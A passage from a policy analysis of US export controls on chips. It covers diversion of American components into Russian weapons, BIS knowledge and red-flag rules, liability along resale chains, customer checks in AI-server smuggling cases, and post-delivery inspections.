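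Even a good audit covers only the distributor's own sales. Analog Devices learned more about later resales by reviewing its whole compliance programme after the invasion. It identified sales by brokers to distributors, resale on the open market and resale on other companies' websites as significant risks, and prohibited them. It also formed a team to look for suspicious orders, and the team blocked $66 million of sales in the company's 2023 financial year. Refusing to supply brokers will make it harder for honest customers who depend on them to find parts, but the company does not have to find out where each broker's chips went.

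The subcommittee's staff made four recommendations to chip makers:

- Answer outside trace requests fully and promptly.
- Audit the company's whole export-control programme every year, and riskier parts of it more often.
- Audit every distributor's export controls every year, using data on its actual sales.
- Regularly submit the company's compliance plan to BIS for comment, a free service that none of the four had used since the invasion.

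The staff answered the objection that chips are too interchangeable to trace by pointing out that banks have to monitor money, which is even more interchangeable. The comparison is only partly fair, because a bank handles the payments it monitors and the bank at the other end usually has similar duties, while a chip maker does not handle a broker's resale and the broker has no general duty to report it to the maker. The comparison works better for customers' names, which chip makers can check against the same kinds of data that banks use.

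### Old, resold or counterfeit parts

Ukrainian agencies publish several counts of the foreign components in Russian weapons. The Senate report cites Ukraine's National Agency for Corruption Prevention, which had documented 2,797 foreign components by February 2024, including 2,007 (72%) that were American. Ukrainian military intelligence's War & Sanctions database, *Foreign components in weapons*, listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons on 13 November 2026. YAC News reported that Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office has catalogued more than 16,000 components from over 30 countries.

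The agencies seem to count differently, and their totals include parts other than chips. The totals also cover only weapons that were recovered and examined, so they cannot be used to estimate how many American chips Russia obtains. They do show that the problem extends well beyond a few manufacturers. Shumlianskyi reports that the Geran-4 shot down in August 2026 had at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them American.

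The companies do not dispute that Russia uses American chips, but they offer explanations that do not involve wrongdoing by the maker. One is that the chips may have been bought before the strict controls of 2022, when Russia could buy such components legally. AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics made this point in a 2026 court filing, according to *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* (Curriden, 2026). Citizen Portal's *Senate hearing reveals old chips fueling Russian weaponry* reported testimony that many of the chips were more than five years old.

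Some of the chips certainly come from stockpiles, but stockpiles cannot explain all of them. Only 12 parts in the August drone had markings that revealed their age. The oldest of these dated from 2024 and seven were from 2026, though the makers Yurchenko names for the 2026 parts are not among the four in the inquiry. CAR's Damien Spleeters told the Senate in February 2024 that a growing share of the American chips in downed weapons dated from after the invasion.

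The second explanation is resale. In May 2026 a lawyer for Texas Instruments told a judge that the companies' products were lawful and that "we don't know how" they had ended up in Russian weapons, as Curriden (2026) reported in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. Vishay, the American company whose name was on the diode, told Yurchenko that it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022 and could not explain the part.

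These replies are believable, given how many times a small chip can change hands, but they are a weak defence of the companies' record-keeping. The four companies told the subcommittee that their direct customers were not the main source of diversion. The staff replied that, if so, the source must be those customers' own customers, which is a reason to audit distributors.

A third possibility is that some of the parts are counterfeit. Investigators identify most chips by their printed markings, which a counterfeiter can copy. Yurchenko therefore writes only that the drone's timing chips had markings "consistent with" those of CTS, an American manufacturer. Testing can help determine whether a chip is genuine. In September 2024 AMD was due to discuss testing recovered chips with American officials and an institute linked to Ukraine's armed forces, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).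 Counterfeits are unlikely to account for most of the American parts. AMD found shipping records for some of the chips that CAR asked about, and it could not have done so for a fake unless the counterfeiter had copied a genuine batch code.

### What has changed since the inquiry

The companies made or planned several changes while a Senate committee was scrutinising them. Texas Instruments began to work with CAR and to screen customers against the Trade Integrity Project, a free list of firms in third countries that have supplied Russia. Analog Devices said that it would audit all its distributors' export controls annually from its 2025 financial year and seek an independent assessment of its own programme. Intel had new policies under review. Only the Texas Instruments changes had begun when the committee's staff reported.

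The government has not required such measures. In December 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a second report under the same title, this time about BIS. The staff found that BIS did not require a chip maker's compliance programme to contain any particular element or undergo outside review. They also thought BIS's fines were too small to change companies' behaviour, and blamed Congress for underfunding the agency.

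Fines have since become much larger, but mainly for exports to China. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS imposed six corporate penalties totaling $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to a tabulation by the law firm Gibson Dunn reported by YAC News. Two of the six also involved China. Over the same period, BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for exports to China, and the chip-design software company Cadence $95 million. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the bureau's penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. That may well be right, but the six Russian cases would probably do little to make distributors check customers with links to Russia more carefully.

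In December 2025, five Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks, or their representatives, filed suits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and Mouser, alleging that the companies knew or should have known that buyers were passing their chips to Russia. According to Curriden (2026), in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*, the companies had the cases moved to federal court, which consolidated them. The companies then asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs had not identified which chips were in the weapons that injured them or shown that a breach of export controls had helped Russia get those chips.

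Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. Curriden (2026) reported that he rejected the companies' argument that federal law barred the claims, but ruled that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the companies' conduct caused their injuries. The first part of the ruling leaves some room for a better-documented case, but the evidence would be hard to gather. A missile may destroy most of its own electronics. Even if a chip survives with a legible batch code, the plaintiffs would need records from the maker, the distributor and every broker in between to connect it to a careless sale. Those records are poor, which also makes diversion easy.

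### Which chips can be traced

For a small, cheap chip, a maker can realistically identify the batch, the distributors that received it and, if those distributors report honestly, their customers. Beyond that point, the maker will usually lose track of the individual chip. Governments and companies can still look for the traders who keep buying chips for Russia, and 2024 customs data suggest this is a better use of their time than tracing individual chips.

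AI chips are much better suited to individual tracing than mass-market chips. They have serial numbers, and each is valuable enough to justify recording that number at every sale. A server full of them also needs a building with substantial power and cooling, whereas a timing chip can sit in a drawer for years before someone builds it into a drone.

Many products fall between the two, and the same company may sell both kinds. TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms* reported in September 2026 that Ukraine had found an AMD programmable chip in a Russian Iskander-1000 ballistic missile. Livingstone lists Nvidia among the companies whose components Russia still acquires. Those components are presumably small products, since an H100 uses far too much power for a missile. A rule requiring makers to trace their chips would therefore have to apply to particular products, not whole companies.

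## What the law expects a seller to know

The EAR has no general rule requiring a chip maker to track its products after sale. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a briefing from an American group that researches illicit trade, overstates the regulations when it says they require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. A seller must get a licence for its own sale if the regulations require one for that chip, destination or buyer. It is liable for a later buyer's breach only if it knew about the breach or deliberately avoided finding out.

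### Knowledge and red flags

The legal meaning of "knowledge" is broader than the everyday one. Under BIS's definition, people know of a circumstance if they are certain of it or aware of a "high probability" that it exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. So a reseller who thinks a shipment is almost certainly going on to China, and decides not to ask, legally knows that it is going there.

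This standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and in American anti-bribery law since 1988, where it helps the authorities pursue companies that pay bribes through agents. According to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, the central question is "What did you really think was happening?" A seller who was careless but never suspected anything probably did not have knowledge in this sense.

BIS explains what it expects of sellers in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. The seller first looks for red flags, signs that the goods may be going to a forbidden user, use or place. If it finds none, it has "no affirmative duty" to check what the customer has told it, unless a specific rule requires a check. If it finds one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then reconsider the sale. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should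 drop the sale or give BIS the facts, for example in a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

BIS lists 29 red flags, one of which it has suspended. Many are old and simple, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Orders that don't fit the buyer's business, like the bakery's, still come up. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export AI chips to China through a Florida property company called Janford Realtor, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Prosecutors said Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

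One red flag that bears directly on resale arises when the seller cannot tell who will ultimately own or use the goods, for instance because the buyer is a distributor that would never use them itself. BIS says sellers would typically know the users of certain goods, including advanced computing items. Read literally, the red flag covers almost every AI server that a distributor orders for stock. But BIS's example is chipmaking equipment, which suppliers ordinarily customise or install for a particular user, and many AI servers are more standard products. It is unclear how much a server maker has to find out before it fills an ordinary stock order.

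A seller cannot escape these duties by keeping itself ignorant. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company that has its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the real end use or destination. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the firm's knowledge, so a company may be liable for a sale its senior managers never heard about.

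### Civil and criminal penalties

BIS brings civil cases and the Justice Department brings criminal ones, often at the same time. To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. An individual can go to prison for up to 20 years.

BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the seller broke the rules wilfully. If the seller itself exported without a required licence, BIS generally does not have to prove knowledge either. If a clerk misreads a chip's specifications and the company sends the chip to China without the required licence, the company has still broken the rules. BIS can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher.

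The EAR prohibit a company from proceeding with a transaction if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS would normally have to show that a chip maker had such knowledge to penalise it for a forbidden export by someone else, such as a diverter three sales later.

A company can face both kinds of case over the same exports. Cadence's $95 million civil penalty was part of a joint settlement in July 2025 that also included $45 million in forfeitures.

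### Who is liable for a diverted chip

Suppose that in early November 2026 Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker in California. The server maker sells the finished server to an American distributor, which exports it to a reseller in Malaysia. The reseller sells it to a local trader, who says it is for a Malaysian firm but ships it to Shenzhen without a licence. At that time a sale to Malaysia needed no licence unless the chips were for a company from China or another embargoed country.

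The trader is clearly liable, because shipping the server from Malaysia to China was a re-export that needed a licence.

The reseller thought it was making a lawful local sale, and its liability depends largely on how the trader behaved before the sale. If the trader named a plausible user, paid from his own account and accepted the usual installation, the reseller could believe him. If he declined installation, paid through an unrelated company in Hong Kong and wanted the server delivered to a freight forwarder, the reseller had to ask questions. If it handed over the server without getting a convincing answer, BIS could argue that it knew the server would be illegally exported.

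The distributor saw only the reseller's order and perhaps the name of a declared user, which was less than the reseller saw. It could rely on that name unless something contradicted it. BIS treats statements in export documents as continuing in effect, so anyone who has made one must report a material change when they learn of it. In the earlier example of the university that cancelled its order, a distributor that had named the university to BIS would have had to correct the statement as soon as it heard about the cancellation, but it had no duty to check with the university.

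Nvidia and the server maker each made a domestic sale to an established company. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a chip maker or server maker is not responsible for what happens after resale unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Neither company learned anything about the trader, so neither is liable. Nvidia's position could change if someone in Shenzhen later asked it to repair the server. Doubt about whether an item ever had the licence it needed is a red flag, and Nvidia would have to resolve that doubt before making the repair.

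Prosecutions have also focused on people close to the alleged diversion. In the best-known case, prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. One of them, a Taiwanese broker, agreed in November 2026 to plead guilty to four counts, while a co-founder of the company has pleaded not guilty. EconoTimes notes that neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Under BIS's guidance, however, an employee's knowledge can be treated as the company's.

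### Does it pay not to look?

These rules seem to favour a seller that learns as little as possible. A seller has to ask questions once it becomes aware of a red flag, and has to correct a statement once it receives new information. A server maker that asks distributors who their customers are will find more contradictions than a competitor that never asks, and it must resolve each one or lose the sale.

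In 2004, BIS proposed revising the definition of knowledge and adding a safe harbour, which would have given legal protection to sellers that had taken certain steps. But the definition in force in August 2026 matched the one BIS had proposed to replace, and BIS's current guidance offers no safe harbour. Careful checks reduce a seller's risk, but BIS may still find them insufficient.

Deliberate ignorance is no defence for a seller, so a manager cannot protect the company by telling the sales staff not to ask. BIS bans companies from shutting out information that reaches them "in the normal course of business", but it does not require them to collect anything new. A chip maker that told its distributors to stop sending customer names would break this rule, but one that had never asked for the names probably would not, unless it had some other reason for suspicion. Texas Instruments' online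 shop, which recorded only that a customer had ticked a box about military use, seems closer to the second case.

A seller's knowledge also includes information it gathered for another purpose. For its investors, Nvidia estimates how much its indirect customers buy. If those estimates pointed to a forbidden user, Nvidia could not safely ignore them just because its finance department had prepared them.

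Jensen Huang's concession to the Senate that smuggling happens probably makes little difference to Nvidia's liability. If a maker knows that buyers divert 2% of its chips but not which ones, any particular order has only a 2% chance of involving a violation, which is far below a "high probability". The maker would be at far greater legal risk if it had good evidence against one customer and kept supplying that customer.

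So the critics are mostly right about chip makers, which sell to reputable companies and rarely meet a suspicious buyer. They are less right about resellers, because the reseller in the example dealt with the trader in person and would have had to ignore the warning signs itself.

### Why foreign resellers are hard to reach

The EAR apply to the Malaysian reseller as much as to the American distributor. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign firm without another government's consent. But in a criminal case, the Justice Department has to indict the suspect and have them arrested, which may require extradition.

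Neither is much of a threat to a small company that has no American assets and whose director stays in their home country. Prosecutors say that one of the men charged in the Super Micro case, a former general manager of the company's Taiwan business, lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

Resellers inside China are even harder to reach. C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales. Some of these sales may well have broken the EAR, but American investigators cannot search a reseller's office in China, and the Chinese authorities have little reason to help them.

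BIS has more influence over foreign companies that need American goods or customers. In January 2026 a European company agreed to a $1.5 million settlement because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, Morrison Foerster reported. A company like that presumably wants to keep buying from American suppliers, whereas a trading company that exists for a few shipments does not. If BIS blacklists the trading company, its owners can set up another.

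Local prosecutors may be more useful. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 advanced AI servers entered China. The prosecutors can question witnesses and search premises in Taiwan without asking another government for help. Such prosecutions require a local government that wants to bring the case and a local law that covers the conduct.

### What has changed since 2025

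BIS has kept the old definition of knowledge, but it has increased the number of sales in which a seller must establish certain facts before shipping, whether or not anything looks suspicious. The main changes stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Change | Destinations or buyers | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag guidance on AI chips | Sales with a risk of diversion | May 2025 | Guidance, not a separate licence requirement |
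| Affiliates Rule | Companies owned by firms on certain restricted lists | Published September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Conditions for H200-class licences | Users in China and Macau | 15 January 2026 | In force |
| Guidance on buyers' headquarters | Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate | 31 May 2026 | Confirms a requirement dating from 17 November 2023 |
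| Five-country licence requirement | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | 19 November 2026 | In force as an interim rule |

BIS issued the red-flag guidance when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance describes common diversion tactics and adds warning signs specific to data centres. One of these is a site that lacks the power, cooling or space for the chips its operator has ordered. A seller can check this without knowing anything about the operator's customers. Such guidance does not create a new offence, but a seller will find it harder to argue that it did not see the significance of a warning sign once BIS has published it.

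In May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad, which dates from November 2023, still applied. Exporters had asked about this because the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of the requirement and BIS had then declined to enforce that rule. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already held.

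A seller has to check who owns a buyer even if the order looks normal, which is a heavier duty than asking questions when something seems wrong. But the duty covers only the seller's own transaction, so the seller does not have to investigate everyone the buyer might later resell to.

Under the Affiliates Rule, a seller that knew a foreign party to the sale had an owner on one of the restricted lists would also have to determine the size of that owner's stake. If it could not, it might need a licence. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027, so sellers do not yet have this duty.

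The conditions for selling H200-class chips to China put more of the work on the licence applicant. The applicant must obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's customer checks and send it to BIS with a description of the site's physical security. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military use. An application that includes neither the required certification nor a commitment to supply it before export goes back to a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each one closely.

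The independent laboratory measures only the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. These tests don't help identify the user. For that, BIS has the applicant's certifications and the recipient's account of its own checks, which BIS says it will routinely verify.

The five-country requirement is the biggest change for resale. If the distributor in the earlier example received its order in December 2026, it would need a licence to send the server to the Malaysian reseller. The reseller would need authorisation too, because the rule covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. BIS would therefore have a chance to examine the trader before he received the server. It had no such chance in a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes. Shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore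 left the United States with paperwork that appeared valid, and prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time.

According to Morrison Foerster, the exception for American companies depends on who receives or uses the chips. An American trading company that only places the order for a Malaysian user therefore would not seem to qualify. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms.

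The same rule restores earlier licence requirements for countries that BIS groups together over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. A diverter could then use a reseller in a country outside all these groups. The seller would have to ask again only if it noticed a red flag, unless the buyer's ownership triggered a licence requirement.

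## Checks on buyers before a sale

Until a red flag appears, the law largely lets sellers decide how closely to examine a buyer. Two cases from 2023 and 2024 show how much that decision matters. In both, the buyer had named an end user, as sellers usually ask buyers to do. In one, a server maker sold 205 H100s for a customer in Singapore that American officials later could not find. In the other, an order worth about $170 million collapsed after Nvidia tried and failed to verify the supposed user in Thailand.

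### From first enquiry to shipment

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia asks an American server maker for 100 servers containing H100s in December 2026. The server maker first has to establish who the company is. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters mostly do this by collecting the customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements from the customer itself. Some also check the answers against the local business register. The server maker also needs the name of the company's ultimate parent, because a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as a Chinese buyer.

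It then screens these names against government lists. The Entity List is the best known, but BIS also keeps a Denied Persons List, a Military End-User List and an Unverified List, which covers companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. The Treasury keeps its own sanctions lists. Software can check a name against all of them in seconds. A company founded last month will not be on any of them, so BIS also treats it as a red flag if a customer's address is the same as a listed party's or similar to it.

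Before accepting an order, a server maker can ask for an end-user certificate, the buyer's signed statement of who will use the servers, where and for what. Sellers also use such paperwork to make sure that buyers know the rules. Under the *Export Compliance Policy* of Uvation, which sells AI servers, buyers acknowledge that H100s and several other Nvidia chips are restricted, and that changing the end user within the same country counts as a "transfer" under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

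A certificate can make it easier to punish a buyer for lying, even though it cannot prevent the lie. In the $390 million Singapore case, prosecutors allege that the accused defrauded Dell and Super Micro with false declarations about end use, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers*. The accused had allegedly promised not to pass the servers to unauthorised third parties. Because the charge is fraud, prosecutors can concentrate on what the buyers told the sellers, regardless of what American export law required.

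Red flags can appear at any stage, and the person who sees one may not work in compliance. An accountant may notice that an unrelated company has paid the deposit, or a shipping clerk may notice that the delivery address is a warehouse. BIS warns sellers of AI chips about consignees that do not normally need large numbers of chips, such as banks, mail centres, freight forwarders and retailers outside electronics. It also warns about declared end users that have no premises of their own.

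If the sale needs a licence, as sales to Malaysia generally have needed since November 2026, the server maker applies through BIS's online system and can list the end users in an appendix. BIS is the first party outside the trade that has to look at the buyer. It can compare the application with information that no seller has, such as other companies' applications and its own investigations. But BIS generally keeps licensing information confidential, so a seller would not normally learn if it had rejected a competitor's application to supply the same customer.

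Once the licence arrives, the server maker can compare the delivery address with the certificate one last time and ship the servers.

### Why the evidence comes from the buyer

Most of the server maker's file on the Malaysian company came from the company itself. The main exceptions are the government lists and the business register, and even a register may contain little more than what the founders declared. A seller's staff can check whether the documents agree with one another, but a dishonest buyer will usually have made them consistent.

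The file also tends to stop at the immediate customer. If the Malaysian company were a reseller, the server maker could refuse to ship until the reseller answered questions, but it would have no contract with the reseller's customer and perhaps no way to contact it. A reseller ordering for stock may not have a customer yet. If it names one, it is promising how another company will behave, and even an honest reseller cannot know what that company will do with the servers next year. The law reinforces this focus on the immediate customer, since a seller is mainly responsible for its own transaction.

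Sellers have the least reason to ask about the end user when the buyer is American, because a domestic sale needs no export licence. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that used straw purchasers, who buy on someone else's behalf, and warehouses in the United States to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises companies to identify the end user of AI chips even when the buyer is based in the United States, and to consider asking for certificates when selling or reselling them.

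### The Singapore customer that BIS could not find

The California case also began with a domestic sale. In 2023 ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, bought 205 H100s from Super Micro and said they were for a customer in Singapore. American export-control officers later found no such company at the address given, according to Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China*.

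In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX with exporting chips to China without a licence. The complaint contains accusations, not findings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* summarises it and notes that ALX was founded shortly after the United States began to require licences for such chips.

Super Micro could have found out before the sale that ALX was little more than a year old at most. A company that new, seeking 205 of the world's most sought-after chips for an overseas customer, warranted some questions. But many honest firms started during the AI boom, so ALX's age alone would not have shown that anything was wrong. An independent check of the Singapore address probably would have, and it would have cost very little compared with the chips.

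A government check after the sale therefore exposed the false customer. Investigators then built a much stronger case from records that Super Micro would not normally see. Export records, business records and company websites indicated that ALX had made at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed recipients had paid ALX. It had instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Any one of these facts might have an innocent explanation, but together they strongly suggest that the declared recipients were not the real customers.

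The officers' discovery did not show where the 205 chips were. The court papers state only that ALX "appears" to have shipped the products to different end users. A seller or official who learns before a sale that the declared end user is false has good grounds to stop it, but if they learn this after delivery, the chips still have to be found.

### The Thai order that Nvidia questioned

In October 2023 a businessman from Atlanta, who said he was acting for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California server maker for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certification that the servers were not destined for China or any other country subject to heightened controls, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

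This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, which announced charges against the businessman and two associates in March 2026. They too are presumed innocent. The department did not name the companies, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identified the chip maker as probably Nvidia and the server maker as probably Super Micro. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro of wrongdoing.

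The certification does not seem to have worried anyone. The doubts began when the businessman, emailing about an upcoming compliance review, asked the server maker to copy his two associates. The server maker replied that one associate's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. It also said that American companies could not sell to businesses or end users headquartered in China.

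In early February 2024, Nvidia reviewed the order itself because the sale also needed its approval. It tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. CRN reported that the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money because Nvidia's employees had raised suspicions. Early that year, an anonymous tipster also sent BIS screenshots of emails about the deal, which gave investigators a lead.

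Nvidia told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well". In this case the process did work, because Nvidia looked past its direct buyer and tried to verify the declared end user while it still controlled the supply of chips. Nvidia's sales records end with the server maker, but it can sometimes check a user further down the chain before it supplies the chips, when the server maker has a strong reason to cooperate.

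One blocked order does not show how many others got through. Dent (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, published in October 2026, that US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. After the Thai refusal, the same businessman tried again in April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He tried to order another 500 servers from the same server maker for a second Thai company, and signed another end-user certification. That deal also failed, but nearly two years passed before anyone was charged. A different server maker might not have known about either attempt, because one company's refusal to sell does not by itself put a buyer on a government list.

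In both cases someone tried to verify the named user instead of accepting the buyer's word. In Thailand this happened before the sale, so Nvidia kept its chips, but in California it happened too late. Sellers of AI servers could make this check routine for large orders, using contact details they find themselves. The check works well if the named user is invented or knows nothing about the order, but much less well if the user is part of the scheme. In the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the buyer's own executives helped prepare false records showing that it was the end user, so they would presumably have said the same if the seller had called.

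### Corporate records and independent audits

Avellar and Grunewald, whose study the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy first published in August 2026, propose two ways to strengthen these checks. One is an enhanced know-your-customer check, which BIS would require in defined high-risk cases, such as orders that don't fit the buyer's business. The seller would collect more than it usually does:

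- the buyer's parent companies, subsidiaries and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it), with the size of their stakes;
- the names of its executives, directors and large shareholders;
- the intended use and the address where the chips will run;
- signed statements that the buyer will not use the chips for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

Much of this information would still come from the buyer, but the seller would compare it with corporate filings and other public records. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen already search these records for links between companies. For example, a search might reveal that the largest shareholder of a buyer in Malaysia is a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List, even though the shareholder itself is not listed. The seller would then certify to BIS that it had verified the buyer's ownership and resolved any red flags.

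AMD used similar software during the Senate inquiry into Russian weapons, and the results suggest that it finds firms that simple name matching misses. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with old or incomplete data may miss a sophisticated buyer with a complex ownership structure, and suggest that BIS may eventually have to accredit the platforms.

The second proposal is to have outside auditors confirm that sellers made the checks in BIS's guidance and did not avoid inconvenient information. BIS could require a report on every customer that bought more than a set number of restricted chips within 12 months. This would give managers a reason to make checks that might lose them a sale. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, so BIS would have to create one.

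A seller that wanted to avoid an audit might not report that a customer had crossed the threshold. To prevent this, BIS would use computers to compare the reports with licences, shipping records and invoices, and flag any large customer that had not been reported. This would work fairly well for exports from the United States, but less well if a buyer spread its orders among several companies whose common owner nobody had identified.

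The study also covers a simpler comparison between a customer's declared use and its line of business. It gives the three checks these ratings:

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of sellers' checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |

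"Established" means that export-control or other verification systems already use the method, and "relatively established" means that an existing method would need some changes. A "medium" check gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated actor could evade it. A moderately resourced adversary could defeat a "low" check used on its own, for instance by buying a company whose business would justify a large order. The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods on real or simulated sales.

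"Medium" seems fair, and perhaps slightly generous for buyers like those in the two cases. A search of corporate records might have raised questions about ALX's short history, but it would have exposed the Singapore customer only if someone had also searched for that company. In the Thai case, the associate with a company in China was not a party to the order, so a search would not have included him until the businessman mentioned him. The study's list of documents does include the address where the chips will run, and BIS could improve the proposal by requiring the seller to call or visit that site.

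Even a perfect check describes the buyer only as it was on the day of the sale. Avellar and Grunewald note that enhanced checks cannot be used for ongoing monitoring. If a data-centre company in Malaysia is sold to a Chinese owner six months after buying servers, the server maker's records will be out of date, and the maker may have no reason to check the company again.

### Nvidia's new compliance posts

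On 17 November 2026 Nvidia changed who is responsible for its checks when its board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Nvidia said the committee had three directors, was chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson, and would meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams were to report directly to the committee, and to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, on daily operations.

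The board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November. A week later, Nvidia said that its new compliance chief would report to him and to the board. It had earlier planned to have the compliance chief report through a committee, and the change raised concerns about governance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable because a compliance chief sometimes has to block a profitable sale, which is harder if the person who wants the sale is also the boss. Direct access to the board reduces this problem if the compliance chief can use it without asking Huang first.

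Huang told the Senate on 3 December that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, to work with the team that already assesses sales and looks for red flags. He was also moving the chief security officer to report directly to him. On 7 December, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia hires Russell Reynolds to find its first chief compliance officer*, cited a Bloomberg report that the company had hired a search firm to fill the compliance post.

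In these announcements, Nvidia does not commit to contacting the declared end user of every large order or to asking server makers and distributors for their customers' names. The new officers could introduce such rules, and the Thai case is a good argument for doing so.

Less is known about how AMD checks the buyers of its AI chips. The best evidence is the 2024 Senate inquiry's findings on AMD's audits of distributors, but that inquiry was about chips in Russian weapons. It did not establish whether AMD contacts the end users of servers that other companies build with its chips.

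## Inspections after delivery

Someone generally has to visit a buyer to find out whether it still has its chips six months after the sale. BIS officials do this in end-use checks, and server makers send staff to audit their own customers. In 2025, company auditors and a government officer each inspected warehouses in Southeast Asia where a large customer of Super Micro said it was storing its servers. US prosecutors say that the real servers were already in China and that the machines in the warehouses were replicas.

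### What a visit can confirm

In an end-use check, a BIS official visits a company that is meant to receive or use American goods. The law allows such visits before BIS grants a licence as well as after delivery. After delivery the official tries to establish whether the company is genuine, whether it received what it ordered and, if so, whether it has used the goods up or sent them abroad. BIS then gives the company one of three grades, according to the second report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations:

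- "Favorable" means that BIS detected no violation.
- "Unfavorable" means that BIS found a violation or that the company gave false information.
- "Unverified" means that BIS could not tell, perhaps because it could not find the company or account for the goods.

On average, about a quarter of checks end in one of the two worse grades. BIS does not pick the companies at random, so this share is not an estimate of how much equipment goes missing.

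After an unfavorable check, BIS puts the company on a watch list and examines its licence applications more closely. BIS may refuse a licence or add the company to the Unverified List or the Entity List. Agents from the nearest field office also visit the American exporter to find out what it knew. If the exporter broke the rules unwittingly, the agents explain the violation and tell it to be more careful. The exporter would then struggle to claim that it knew nothing about the customer.

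On a good visit, inspectors can confirm that a data centre exists and that it contains particular AI chips that day, but not where the chips will be next month. They also can't tell from looking at the racks who is using the chips over the internet.

A server maker's staff look for much the same things, but they have no legal power to enter a customer's building, only whatever rights the sales contract gives them. The company can refuse the next order, though, and its staff know the product much better than a government official does. An engineer who builds servers should be able to recognise an empty shell within minutes. The main weakness of these inspections is that the company is checking a customer it would like to keep.

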